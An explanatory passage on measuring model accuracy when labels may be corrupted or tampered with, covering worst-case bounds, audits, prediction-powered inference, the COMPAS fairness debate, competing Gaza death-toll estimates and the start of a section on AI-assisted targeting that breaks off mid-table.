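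Recall can be much less certain than accuracy when the outcome is rare. The invented benefits agency had 1,000 claims, and its software caught 80 of the 100 recorded frauds. Suppose someone may have altered 2% of the labels, or 20 claims. Recall is 100% if the 20 recorded frauds that the software missed were really honest claims, but only 67% (80 out of 120) if it missed another 20 frauds that were recorded as honest. Accuracy can only be between 87% and 91%.

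A corrupter who can forge whole records can also make it impossible to learn the right rule. Diochnos gives a version of a proof by Kearns and Li. Suppose that 90% of cases are of a common kind with a known outcome, and 10% are of a rare kind that is either always fraudulent or always honest. Out of 1,100 records, the corrupter gets 100 at random and replaces each with a forged rare case carrying the wrong label. About 900 genuine common cases and 100 genuine rare ones remain. The data now contain about 100 rare cases marked fraudulent and 100 marked honest, and would look the same whether rare cases were really fraudulent or honest. So when one record in eleven is corrupted, no one can guarantee a model that is wrong on fewer than 10% of cases.

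When the corrupter sees all the training data and chooses which share ε of it to replace, the best possible guarantee is an error rate of about ε. Picking the rule that best fits the corrupted data guarantees only 2ε, because that rule may be wrong on a share ε of the genuine records still in the data, and also on the share ε that the corrupter removed. Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit*, report that this gap stayed open for more than two decades, until Blanc closed it in 2026 with models that partly randomize their answers. Blanc's method was too slow to use. Klivans and colleagues give faster methods, which need a separate set of unlabeled cases that the corrupter has not touched.

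### Comparing two systems

Systems A and B score 91% and 88% on the same 1,000 cases and give different answers on 60 of them. On the other 940, they are both right or both wrong, so those cases cannot affect the difference between the two scores. On each of the 60, exactly one system matches the record. A leads by 30 cases, so it matches on 45 and B on 15.

Altering the label of one of those 45 cases takes a match away from A and gives one to B, which moves the difference by two cases. If somebody alters 20 of them, or 2% of all the labels, A matches on 25 and B on 35. The scores become 89% and 90%, so A's 3-point lead turns into a 1-point deficit. An evaluator who sees scores of 91% and 88% therefore can't rule out that B is better if somebody might have altered 2% of the labels.

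Accidental errors do far less damage. If 2% of labels flipped at random, A's expected lead would shrink from 3 points to 2.88. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a test of how well language models handle the time and memory that programs need, simulated label errors that were systematic but not aimed at any model. In eleven of twelve settings, at most 3 of the 45 or 66 pairs of models changed places. In the remaining setting, which had a 15% error rate, 9 of 66 pairs did. However, a 3-point lead could reverse even when everyone is honest. *Whose Gold?* (2026) estimated that two models less than about 4.3 points apart have at least a 5% chance of swapping places if different people do the labelling.

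Evaluators should calculate the range for the difference directly. Allowing 2 points either way for each system would put A's lead between −1 and +7 points, but the lead cannot be more than 6 points because the systems disagree on only 6% of cases. With 5% of labels in doubt, the separate ranges would give −7 to +13, when the true limits are −6 and +6. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) uses the same idea to compare a proposed model with existing human decisions when some outcomes are missing.

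With some measures, evaluators can't ignore the cases on which systems agree. One is F1, a popular score that combines precision and recall. It is twice the number of correctly flagged cases divided by the sum of flagged cases and actual positives. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with ten cases, four of them positive. One system flags six cases, and a second flags only three of those six. Only one of the three cases on which they disagree is positive, so the second system is more accurate. Its F1 is also higher, at 0.86 to 0.80, if both systems flag the other three positives, but lower, at 0 to 0.20, if neither does. In tests on pairs of real models, with correct labels for every disagreement, calculating the range of possible differences in F1 was enough to make about 79% of choices to within 0.01,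 while calculating a separate range for each model was enough for under 7%.

An attacker can also add forged records, but each one moves the difference by only one case. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) calculates how many corrupted records a leaderboard ranking can withstand, and likewise counts an altered record as about twice as damaging as a forged one. Its guarantee holds even if attackers watch the published figures and time their forgeries accordingly. On Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes between chatbots, it certified that some rankings could withstand about 2,000 forged votes.

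### Reporting the level at which the verdict flips

Since nobody usually knows how much of a record is corrupt, an evaluator can report the result for a range of assumptions. This is called sensitivity analysis. For the two systems it looks like this:

| Labels altered, at most | A's true accuracy | B's true accuracy | A's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91% | 88% | 3 |
| 0.5% | 90.5–91.5% | 87.5–88.5% | 2 to 4 |
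| 1% | 90–92% | 87–89% | 1 to 5 |
| 1.5% | 89.5–92.5% | 86.5–89.5% | 0 to 6 |
| 2% | 89–93% | 86–90% | −1 to 6 |

The finding that A is better holds until 1.5% of the labels are in doubt, which is half of its lead. Other findings from the same data can hold with more labels in doubt. For example, the finding that A is at least 85% accurate holds up to 6%.

People who disagree about how corrupt the record is can use the same table to see whether their disagreement matters. But they can't tell which row is right from the table or the record alone. Horowitz and Manski point out that without an upper limit on errors, the data place no restriction on the truth. They quote a statistics textbook's suggestion that 1% to 10% of gross errors is normal in routine data. By that standard, A's lead would be in doubt if the errors were deliberate, though probably not if they were accidental.

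More detailed assumptions narrow the ranges. The basic version, which *Skip sequencing* (2008) explains, assumes only that the recorded and true outcomes match in at least a certain share of cases. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes ranges that Molinari derived under various assumptions about the extent and type of misclassification.

### Do findings of racial bias survive biased arrest data?

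In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the COMPAS risk score had a higher false-positive rate and a lower false-negative rate for Black defendants than for white ones. Critics replied that COMPAS was well calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score were rearrested at similar rates whatever their race. Both sides used rearrest to measure reoffending. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) asked how these findings would change if some white defendants had reoffended without being caught.

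They vary only the share of white defendants who are hidden reoffenders. For simplicity, they assume that nobody is arrested for a crime they did not commit and that the arrest data for Black defendants are correct. The share can therefore be read as the extra reoffending that goes unseen among white defendants.

The finding that COMPAS is well calibrated was fragile. It could fail if hidden reoffenders made up 4% of white defendants, depending on their scores, and at 7% it could fail whatever their scores. A second test compared rearrest rates at each score from 1 to 10. In that test, 20 hidden reoffenders were enough to make it fail if they all had a score of 8, and with a limit on how many could share a score, it took 30. AUC was about 0.69 for both races in the arrest data. With 5% hidden reoffenders, the true AUC for white defendants could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76. With 12%, it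 could be anywhere from 0.51, which is close to guessing, to 0.84, which is very good.

ProPublica's finding was more robust. A common reply was that unequal error rates are a by-product of unequal reoffending rates. If hidden reoffenders were 12% of white defendants, the two races would reoffend at the same rate. But under most assumptions about those people's scores, the racial gaps in error rates would then be larger than in the arrest data. Fogliato and colleagues found that no amount of hidden reoffending could make both error rates equal across the two races at the cut-off score used.

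They also built a risk tool from Pennsylvania sentencing data and tested it on 55,031 offenders. Judged by arrests, the tool overestimated the risk of white offenders. That bias could disappear if 3% of white offenders had reoffended without being arrested, and above 13% the tool might be underestimating their risk instead. In the score-by-score test, the bias could disappear if 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest.

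These results are worst cases. Fogliato and colleagues think that hidden reoffenders probably have a mixture of scores, which would make the extreme results too pessimistic. That is a fair point when uneven policing causes the label errors, but it is less reassuring when someone chooses which labels to change, because that person would aim for the extremes.

### Checking a random sample

An evaluator can avoid guessing the level of corruption by auditing a random sample of cases. Suppose the evaluator checks the true outcomes of 400 randomly chosen cases with a reliable but more expensive method, and finds that the system was wrong in 40. The estimated error rate is 10%, with a standard error of √(0.10 × 0.90 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 13%.

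The margin of error depends on the number of cases checked, not the size of the full dataset, so a random 400 cases out of 10 million are as informative as a random 400 out of 10,000. An evaluator who wants a guarantee without the usual approximations can use Hoeffding's inequality, which Diochnos sets out. Its margin also depends only on the number of cases checked, and for 400 cases it is 6.8 points instead of 3.

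Checking more cases narrows the interval, but halving its width takes four times as many cases. Adding entries to a corrupted record does not remove the uncertainty caused by wrong labels. If more than about 3% of the labels may be wrong, we can learn less about accuracy from a million entries than from 400 checked cases.

Estimating recall takes a larger sample when the outcome is rare. If 10% of claims are fraudulent, a random sample of 400 claims contains about 40 frauds, and an estimated recall of 80% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. If 1% are fraudulent, the sample contains about four frauds, too few to say much about recall.

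Comparing two systems can take fewer checks, because the evaluator can sample only the cases on which they disagree. Suppose A and B disagree on 6% of a large dataset. The evaluator checks 200 of those disagreements and finds that A was right in 150. That puts A's lead in accuracy between 2.3 and 3.7 percentage points. A sample of 200 cases from the whole dataset would include only about 12 disagreements, and the interval would be about −0.4 to 6.4. Sampling only disagreements shows which system is better but not how accurate either one is.

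### Combining a trusted sample with an untrusted record

A corrupted record may still contain useful information. Prediction-powered inference, a method introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), uses a small trusted sample to measure the error in a large untrusted dataset and then subtracts it. The untrusted data are normally a model's predictions, but the method makes no assumption about their quality, so they could equally be doubtful labels. For an average, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, give the formula as:

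estimate = average of the untrusted values + average of (true value − untrusted value) in the trusted sample

Suppose a record of 100,000 cases lists the system as wrong in 6.5% of them. The evaluator audits 400 cases and finds 40 errors, of which the record shows only 24. The record therefore misses errors in 4% of the audited cases, so the estimated error rate is 6.5% + 4% = 10.5%, with an interval of about 8.6% to 12.4%. Without the record, the evaluator would have to audit more than 900 cases to get an interval this narrow.

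If the untrusted data are bad enough, adding them to the trusted sample can make the estimate less precise. *PPI++* (2023) weights the untrusted data by how informative they prove to be, so the estimate is essentially never less precise than one from the trusted sample alone. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many trusted labels to collect, and warns that researchers who treat predictions as trusted labels will collect too few.

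All of this requires the audited cases to be chosen at random. Song and colleagues show that when the chance of having a trusted label depends on the outcome itself, every method they consider is biased, including using only the trusted sample.

### When the audited party can affect the checks

Suppose the operator learns which 400 cases the auditor will check and quietly corrects the record for those cases. The record then matches the audit in all 400, so the measured correction is zero. Prediction-powered inference now gives an error rate of 6.5% with a margin of 0.15 points, which is wrong but looks far more precise than the earlier estimate. An auditor who ignored the record and counted errors in the sample would still find 10%, unless the operator had learned which cases were in the sample early enough to have senior staff review those 400 decisions before they took effect.

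The remedy is for the auditor to copy the outputs and the record, and only then draw the sample, using a random method whose result neither side can predict or control. The method can be public, which is an advantage over audits that search for suspicious-looking labels. In one test in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), the search method that worked best against an unsuspecting attacker found only 1.4% of the altered labels once the attacker knew about it, while a cruder method found 58.5%.

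Random checks are good at catching widespread tampering. If somebody has altered 2% of the labels, 400 random checks will miss all of the altered ones about 3 times in 10,000, but 10 checks will miss them all 82% of the time. The auditor can do better by checking the labels that a corrupter would gain most by altering. In the comparison of A and B, the corrupter placed all 20 altered labels among the 60 disagreements. Ten random checks among those 60 would miss them all about 1% of the time.

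Operators may also influence which cases the auditor sees. Suppose 40 of 400 sampled files are missing, and the auditor finds 24 errors in the other 360. Leaving out the missing files gives an error rate of 6.7%. But if operators can hide errors by losing files, all 40 could be errors, and the rate for the sample is between 6% and 16%. Reporting that range removes the operator's incentive to lose files. A similar problem arises when the auditor's "true" outcomes come from documents that the operator wrote. The audit can then be wrong about the same cases as the record, and a larger sample will not fix this.

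The inspection game is the standard game-theory model of how often to check. Suppose a hospital gains $100,000 by falsifying a month's records if nobody checks them, and loses $900,000 if a regulator does. Falsifying breaks even when the regulator checks 10% of months, since 90% × $100,000 equals 10% × $900,000. If a check costs $5,000 and an undetected falsification does $100,000 of harm, checking is worthwhile for the regulator only when the chance of falsification is at least 5%. If neither side can commit in advance, the only stable outcome is that the regulator checks 10% of months at random and the hospital falsifies records in 5% of months.

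In this model, raising the penalty to $1.9 million means the regulator needs to check only 5% of months, but it doesn't reduce falsification. The hospital still falsifies 5% of months, because that rate depends on the regulator's costs and not on the penalty. The regulator can stop the falsification if it can commit to checking slightly more often than the break-even rate, even in years when it finds nothing. The model assumes that every check uncovers any falsification. If only half did, the break-even rate at the original penalty would double from 10% to 20%.

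When nobody can establish the true outcomes, an evaluator might use peer prediction, which pays several reviewers in a way that rewards honest answers. One such scheme pays reviewers for how often they agree on the same case, minus how often their answers to different cases match. The subtraction is needed because reviewers paid only for agreement could all answer "no harm" every time. Suppose that half of all cases involve harm and that two honest reviewers are each right 90% of the time, independently. They agree on 82% of cases, and their answers to different cases match 50% of the time, so each scores 0.32. Two reviewers who always answer "no harm" match 100% of the time on both the same case and different cases, so each scores zero.

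Reviewers who collude can still beat this scheme. If they agree to answer "harm" for every even-numbered file, their answers match 100% of the time on the same file and 50% of the time on different files, so each scores 0.50, more than for honest work. They would also score well without meaning to cheat if they both relied on the same misleading summary from the operator. The evaluator can discourage collusion by secretly verifying some files and paying for correct answers on those, since the even-number rule would be right only half the time, but this requires the trusted check that peer prediction was supposed to replace.

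## How are war deaths counted when the parties dispute the number?

Auditing a random sample requires a set of cases to sample from and a check that both sides trust. Wars rarely offer either, because no complete register of the dead exists, outsiders often can't reach the places where people died, and the institutions that keep records usually belong to one of the parties. Researchers therefore compile lists of named victims, survey a sample of households, or use capture–recapture, which uses the overlap between incomplete lists to estimate how many deaths are missing from all of them. All three have produced figures for the war in Gaza, which began with the Hamas-led attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, and critics have challenged each of them.

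### Named lists

If a list of the dead gives names, ages and identity numbers, outsiders can check it for duplicates and for people who turn out to be alive. The same list can miss some deaths and include false entries, so its total may be too low or too high.

In Gaza the list comes from the Ministry of Health, which Hamas runs. Epstein (2025), in *Assessing the Gaza Death Toll After Eighteen Months of War*, describes how the ministry builds it:

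1. Hospitals and morgues enter deaths in an electronic database.
2. Since January 2024, families have also reported deaths through an online form, including deaths of people buried under rubble.
3. A judicial committee reviews the families' reports. Until October 2024 the ministry added them without review.
4. Every few months the ministry publishes a new list, with some names added and others removed.

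The list of 23 March 2025 had 50,021 names, of which 38,952 came from hospitals and morgues and 11,069 from families. Nearly all the entries had a name, age, sex, date of birth and valid identity number. In April 2024, more than 17% of entries had been incomplete.

Hamas has an obvious motive to inflate the number. Sergio DellaPergola, a demographer at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argued in the newspaper *Haaretz* in July 2025 that data from Gaza's health ministry are not credible because the ministry is "itself a political subject". Michael Spagat, an economist who studies war deaths, replied in the same newspaper that the ministry publishes names and identity numbers for virtually everyone it counts, and that Israel can check them against its copy of Gaza's population registry (Spagat 2025). Inventing people is therefore risky, but counting a real person who died of a heart attack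 as a war death is much less so.

The list has contained errors. Between August and October 2024 the ministry removed 1,772 entries, three-quarters of which had come from the hospital system. Its head of health information said that living Gazans had complained of being marked as dead. The ministry dropped another 1,896 entries from the March 2025 list, almost 90% of them family reports, because some of these people had died naturally and others were in prison or missing. These removals count somewhat in the ministry's favour, since an office determined to inflate the toll would have little reason to make them. But the false entries had stood for months, and Epstein notes that the ministry added more names than it removed, which hid the removals.

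Epstein found that when the ministry revised its other categories, the "media reports" category, which held 15,070 unnamed deaths at the end of March 2024, moved by exactly the opposite amount. On 14 April 2024, for example, revisions added 121 hospital deaths and 732 family reports, and media reports fell by 853. The published total therefore rose by only 68, the number of new deaths announced that day. The ministry said that it removed one media report for each family report it received. That can't explain why media reports rose by 449 a week earlier, when the ministry cut 449 deaths from the other two categories. Epstein concludes that the category at least partly concealed large revisions, intentionally or not. The category had shrunk to zero by December 2024.

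A second Hamas-run body, the Government Media Office, published its own figures, which fail a consistency check against the ministry's. Its breakdowns for 2 February and 23 March 2025 imply that 122 women and children died in the seven weeks between them. The ministry counted at least 417 in the last six days of that period. News outlets often attributed the media office's figures to the ministry, and the UN relayed them for months.

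The list also omits some deaths. Epstein expects a moderate number of missing deaths, including many fighters, who may die in tunnels or remote areas and whose families face pressure from Hamas to keep quiet. Spagat adds that the ministry's strict criteria led it to remove hundreds of children from the list despite strong evidence on social media that they had died violently.

### Capture–recapture

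Ecologists use capture–recapture to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Researchers apply the same method to war deaths, using lists of the dead as the catches. Suppose one organisation lists 600 deaths and another lists 500, with 200 people on both lists.

1. The first list contains 200 of the 500 people on the second, or 40%.
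2. If the second list is a fair sample of all deaths, the first list contains about 40% of all deaths.
3. The first list has 600 names, so the total is about 600 / 0.40 = 1,500.

Together the lists name 900 people, so an estimated 600 died without appearing on either. The second step assumes that being on one list does not change a person's chance of being on the other. It also assumes that every name is real and that researchers matched the names correctly. In each row below, the true number of deaths is 1,500:

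| Situation | First list | Second list | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 600 | 500 | 200 | 1,500 |
| Both sources reach only the same half of the country | 600 | 500 | 400 | 750 |
| The first list has 60 invented names | 660 | 500 | 200 | 1,650 |
| Both lists have the same 60 invented names | 660 | 560 | 260 | 1,422 |
| Researchers miss 20 matches because of spelling | 600 | 500 | 180 | 1,667 |

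In the second row, 750 people died in the half of the country that both sources reach. The estimate is right for that half but leaves out the deaths in the other half. The opposite error occurs when a death recorded by one source is less likely to be recorded by the other, for instance if families don't report deaths that a hospital has already recorded. The overlap is then too small and the estimate too high.

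Capture–recapture does not detect fabrication. The 60 invented names in the third row match nobody on the second list, so the formula treats them as deaths the second source missed, and the estimate rises by 150. If the forger puts the same invented names on both lists, the estimate falls below the truth, because the extra matches make both lists look more complete.

A third list can show that the first two depend on each other. In the example of the two lists that reach only half the country, a third list that picks up 20% of deaths everywhere would have 300 names. Of those 300 people, 120 are on the first list and 100 are on the second, including 80 who are on both. If the first two lists were independent, only about 40 would be on both (120 × 100 / 300). Researchers can then merge the first two into a single list of 700 names, 140 of which are also on the third. The estimate becomes 700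 × 300 / 140, or 1,500, which is correct.

Researchers usually fit statistical models to the number of people with each of the seven possible patterns of appearance (on the first list only, on the first and second, and so on), then predict how many people are on no list. The models can include a term for dependence between any pair of lists. A model with terms for all three pairs has seven parameters, so it fits the seven counts exactly and the data can't show whether it is wrong. It must also assume that the dependence between two lists is the same for people on the third list as for people who are not. If the third list reached only the same half of the country as the others, all three would look independent and the estimate would again be 750. Estimates of observers' error rates can go wrong in the same way when the observers share their mistakes.

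Dahab, Abdelmagid and colleagues (2019), in *Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan*, show that estimates can depend heavily on the choice of model even when the number of deaths is small. Three lists kept by Sudanese civil society groups named 69 people killed up to the end of February 2019. Estimates of unlisted deaths ranged from 1 to 16 across eight models, each with different assumptions about which lists depended on each other. The highest estimate had an interval of 3 to 127. An average of the models, weighted towards those that fitted better, gave 6 unlisted deaths and a total of 75. Dahab and colleagues warn that all three lists may have missed deaths in small towns and outlying regions, a problem that choosing a different one of the eight models would not fix.

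In a longer dispute, over Peru's conflict of 1980 to 2000, a change of method altered both the estimated death toll and which side was estimated to have killed the most people. Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission had documented about 24,000 deaths and disappearances, and in 2003 it used capture–recapture to estimate a total of about 69,000. It held the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla group, responsible for the largest share. Too few of the Shining Path's victims appeared on several lists for a direct estimate, so the commission's statisticians estimated their number by subtraction. In 2019 the economist Silvio Rendon reanalysed the data with a direct method and estimated about 48,000 deaths, with more caused by the state than by the Shining Path. Two of the commission's statisticians rejected Rendon's method, and members of the original team estimated about 58,000 deaths in a new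 analysis that used an additional list.

Zeina Jamaluddine and co-authors applied capture–recapture to the first nine months of the war in Gaza, in a study that *The Lancet* published in January 2025. They estimated 64,260 deaths from traumatic injury up to 30 June 2024, compared with the ministry's figure of 37,877, according to *Gaza*, a summary from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. The ministry's figure is 41% lower than the estimate, which means the estimate is 70% higher than the ministry's figure. Some press reports confused the two percentages and wrote that the real toll was about 40% higher.

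The three lists were the ministry's hospital records, an online survey in which relatives reported deaths, and obituaries on social media. The obituary list built on earlier work, described in *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip*, in which Airwars, an organisation that tracks casualties, compared names from open sources with the official lists.

Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*, point out two weaknesses in the study. The first two lists came from the ministry, which limits the study's independence from official figures. The published 95% interval was 55,298 to 78,525, but the intervals from all the plausible models ran from 47,457 to 88,332. The bottom of that wider range is still well above the ministry's count.

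Dependence between the lists could make the estimate too high or too low, and it is hard to tell which. A family whose relative is already in the morgue's records may not fill in a form, which would make the estimate too high. But a family with a phone and a working connection can both fill in the form and post an obituary, which would make it too low. Separately, the false entries that the ministry later removed would push the estimate up, because a living person on one list would normally have no match on the others.

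### Household surveys

Researchers can estimate deaths without lists by running a survey. They choose places at random, then households within those places, and ask someone in each household who lived there before the war and what has happened to each person. They then scale up the deaths they find to the whole population. This works even if no ministry recorded the deaths, as long as the households are representative.

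Iraq is the best-known example of surveys producing conflicting death counts. In 2006 Gilbert Burnham and colleagues surveyed 1,849 households and estimated about 601,000 violent deaths since the invasion of 2003, with an interval of roughly 426,000 to 794,000. A survey of 9,345 households by Iraqi government agencies and the World Health Organization estimated 151,000 violent deaths over nearly the same period, with an interval of 104,000 to 223,000. The intervals are too far apart for chance to explain the difference, so at least one of the surveys must have been badly biased. Some critics argued that Burnham's interviewers chose too many homes near main streets, where attacks were more likely. Burnham's team disputed this but did not release enough detail about how the interviewers had picked streets to settle the question. One of those critics, Michael Spagat, later led the Gaza survey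 and faced a similar accusation.

Spagat and colleagues' interviewers worked in Gaza from 30 December 2024 to 5 January 2025. They could reach only two of its five governorates, Khan Younis and Deir al-Balah, because fighting and Israeli restrictions closed off Northern Gaza, Gaza City and Rafah. Most people from the closed areas had fled to the two open ones, so the researchers sampled them there:

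1. They chose 200 sites: 70 ordinary census areas, 41 blocks of shelters such as schools, and 89 blocks of tents. These numbers matched the share of people living in each kind of place.
2. They assigned each shelter and tent site to one of the closed governorates, and interviewed only households that came from it.
3. At each site they picked ten households. Spagat gives the example of numbering the tents from 1 to 100, drawing a random number from 1 to 10, say 4, and visiting tents 4, 14, 24 and so on.
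4. One person aged 16 or over listed everyone who had lived in the household on 6 October 2023, and only then reported whether each was alive, dead, missing, in prison or elsewhere. Fixing the list first makes it harder to add a dead cousin later.

Of the 2,058 households approached, 2,000 (97.2%) took part. These households had included 9,729 people, 393 of whom had died violently. If everyone in the sample counts equally, each of those deaths represents about 217 in the population, for a total of 85,200. But the sample had too many men and too many small households. The researchers weighted people so that the sample matched known figures for age, sex, household size, home governorate and type of dwelling. This lowered the estimate to 75,200 violent deaths, with a 95% interval of 63,600 to 86,800. The ministry's count for the same period was 49,090, or 35% lower.

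Spagat and colleagues also estimated 8,540 more non-violent deaths than normal, about one for every nine violent deaths. Much larger figures for Gaza usually include indirect deaths of this kind. DellaPergola's essay in *Haaretz*, reposted by JFJFP as *No, 100,000 Palestinians haven’t died in Gaza*, criticizes a figure of 186,000 in *The Lancet*. Spagat and colleagues treat the analysis behind that figure as a projection that non-violent deaths could reach four times the violent ones, which their data up to January 2025 contradict. They think the ratio has probably risen since, because conditions got much worse.

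Several gaps in the survey would make its estimate too low. Nobody could report on a household in which everyone had died. The main estimate also counts an estimated 12,200 missing people as alive. Between 449,000 and 494,000 people were still living in the closed areas, and the researchers assumed that death rates there were the same as among people who had fled. If the rates there were higher, the estimate could rise by 7% to 27%, to between about 80,000 and 96,000.

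On the other hand, respondents may have exaggerated. Interviewers told them they would gain nothing by taking part. The households respondents described averaged 4.9 people, below the known figure of 5.5, which suggests that they were not adding relatives from elsewhere.

One interview team recorded 100 of the 393 violent deaths. Spagat and colleagues report that without this team's data the estimate falls to 64,100, with an interval of 54,100 to 74,100. They kept the data because the team had worked at three shelter sites that prioritized families with casualties and five sites in heavily attacked areas, and because its results did not differ when a supervisor was present.

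In June 2026 *The Lancet Global Health*, which had published the survey, printed a letter from DellaPergola and Mark Zlochin, an independent researcher, who had reanalysed the data. Zlochin (2026), in *Why the Lancet study suggesting a far higher Gaza death toll is deeply flawed*, sets out the case for a general audience. The team that recorded 100 deaths had done only about 8% of the interviews. Its households averaged about 3.7 people, and only 28% of their members were children, compared with about half of Gaza's population. A second team found roughly twice the death rate of the remaining teams, in households averaging 2.8 people. Zlochin calculates that leaving out both teams cuts the estimate by more than a fifth. That would put it below 60,000, though still above the ministry's count.

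The household sizes are harder to explain than the deaths. Heavily attacked areas would have more deaths, but the survey counted people who lived together before the war, so deaths could not have made the households smaller. Spagat and colleagues' weights correct for having too many small households overall, but they don't show why two teams found so many or whether these families resembled other small families in Gaza.

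The letter also used the interviewers' GPS positions. *Top demographers challenge Gaza mortality study, warn of possible double counting* (Eyal, 2026) reports that DellaPergola and Zlochin found that teams mostly visited homes along main roads and sometimes worked outside their assigned areas or covered the same ground as other teams. Zlochin calls the result a "convenience sample", made up of whoever was easiest to reach. If so, the published interval is too narrow, because it allows only for chance. But this does not show that the estimate is too high, since households near main roads could have lost more people than others or fewer.

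Some of the other objections are weaker. AlphaGalileo's *Study Challenges Reliability of Widely Cited Gaza Mortality Survey*, a press release about the letter, mentions "serious doubts" about double counting, because a family that split up during the war might report the same death twice. Spagat had already pointed out in 2025 that both halves would have to be in the sample, which contained only 2,000 of about 400,000 households. If one half is in the sample, the other has about a 1 in 200 chance of being in it too. The chance would be closer to 1 in 10 if both halves lived among the same hundred tents, but even then most split families would report each death once.

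The press release also says the survey's figure for prisoners does not match independent detention figures. Spagat had earlier replied that families may believe a dead relative is in prison, or may have misunderstood the question, and that such errors need not affect the count of deaths. But if some families believed dead relatives were in prison, the survey would have missed those deaths.

DellaPergola and Zlochin could check all this because Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues had published the data and code for *Gaza Mortality Survey*. Critics of the 2006 Iraq survey never had access to as much material.

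### What Israel's military accepts

Israel had long dismissed the Gaza health ministry's figures because Hamas runs it. In late January 2026, several Israeli news outlets reported that the military now accepted a similar number. An official told reporters that "around 70,000 Gazans were killed during the war, not including missing persons" (Ayyub, *Israel military reported to accept death toll of around 70,000 in Gaza*, Reuters, 2026). The official added that the military was working out how many had been fighters. The ministry's count on 28 January was 71,667 (*Israel denies accepting Gaza health ministry death toll*, The New Arab, 2026).

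Military spokesman Nadav Shoshani then wrote that the reported figures "do not reflect official IDF data" and that any publication would come through official channels, according to *Israel broadly accepts Gaza ministry death toll* (Camino Gonzalez, 2026). He did not offer another number.

An admission against one's own interest is usually good evidence, but this one came from unnamed officials and the institution denied it. The reports also leave unclear whether the military had done its own count, checked the ministry's names against the population registry, or only judged the ministry's total plausible. A registry check would be strong evidence that most people on the list are real and dead, but it would do little to find deaths the list missed.

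### When different methods agree

Spagat and colleagues describe the match between their survey and the capture–recapture study as a rare validation of both methods.

| | Capture–recapture | Household survey |
|---|---|---|
| Period from 7 October 2023 to | 30 June 2024 | 5 January 2025 |
| Estimated violent deaths | 64,260 | 75,200 |
| 95% interval | 55,298–78,525 | 63,600–86,800 |
| Ministry's count | 37,877 | 49,090 |
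| Estimated deaths missing from the count | 26,383 | 26,110 |
| Share missing | 41% | 35% |

The two figures for missing deaths are closer than we should expect, since each could easily be off by 10,000. They also depend on which version of the ministry's count is used. The New Arab compares the survey with an official toll of about 45,600, probably the one published at the time, before the ministry added late reports. The survey implies that 39% of deaths were missing from that toll.

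The agreement is good evidence that the ministry did not invent names on a large scale. False names on its lists would tend to inflate the capture–recapture estimate, but they could not affect the survey, which did not use those lists. If the ministry had made up many deaths, the two estimates should therefore have differed. Neither team could have adjusted its fieldwork to match the other's result, because the interviews ended days before the capture–recapture study appeared. The survey also found that women, children and older people made up 56.2% of violent deaths, close to the ministry's 54.0%. That makes it less likely that the ministry had padded its list with women and children, although it does not verify individual names.

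Two methods can still agree because they miss the same people. When a whole family dies, nobody is left to answer an interviewer, fill in the ministry's form or, in many cases, write an obituary. Both estimates would then be too low, and neither could be used to work out by how much. Both could also be too high for unrelated reasons, for example if interviewers had found too many bereaved families while hospitals and relatives had reported different deaths. And with intervals this wide, two studies can agree even if one is wrong by 10,000 deaths.

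A later study can look like a third confirmation even though it partly relies on earlier estimates. In *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation*, Gómez-Ugarte, Chen and colleagues (2025) divide reported deaths by a reporting rate, which is below 1 if the count is too low and above 1 if it is too high. Gaza had 45,541 reported deaths by the end of 2024. A reporting rate of 59% gives an estimate of about 77,000, and a rate of 65% gives about 70,000. The model uses a range of rates, which is better than quoting one corrected total because the results reflect uncertainty about the count. But they based that range on earlier research, including the capture–recapture study, so if their death rates match that study's, this adds little evidence that it was right.

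Even an agreed total would not connect any death to a particular decision. The ministry's public lists do not include dates of death, and the survey had no question about where people died, so neither can be used to determine who died in a given strike, let alone whether AI helped select the target.

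## Does AI-assisted targeting reduce civilian deaths?

No public evidence shows that AI-assisted targeting reduces civilian deaths, and the evidence that it makes individual strikes deadlier is weak. Armies keep secret most of the data that could settle the question. Besides the death toll, an evaluator needs to know which strikes used AI, who the dead were, and what the army would have done without the software.

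A strike can involve AI at several steps, so whether it "used AI" is not always a yes-or-no question. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* follows an invented strike from the first satellite image to the decision to attack. Software translates a text message, matches the phone to its owner, and rates the likelihood that the owner belongs to the enemy army at seven out of ten. An analyst has three minutes to review the rating. A real strike might involve only one of these tools, and they can fail in different ways, such as mistranslating the message or giving the owner the wrong rating.

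The answer depends even more on how many strikes the army would have carried out without AI. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes a year and kills 50 civilians, or 0.5 per strike. The next year it adopts AI targeting software, carries out 300 strikes and kills 90 civilians, or 0.3 per strike. If it would have carried out 300 strikes anyway, it would have killed 150 civilians at the old rate, so the software prevented 60 deaths. If it would have carried out only 100, it would have killed 50, so the software led to 40 more deaths.

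### Project Maven in Somalia

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme, founded in 2017, that uses AI to pick out people, vehicles and other objects in drone video and satellite images. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* recounts that Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. The software company Palantir took on a leading role, and its Maven Smart System combines the data feeds on one screen.

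The US military introduced Maven to Somalia in December 2017, according to a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars and the news site The Intercept, used that date to compare civilian harm before and after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of the investigation, gives these figures:

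| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
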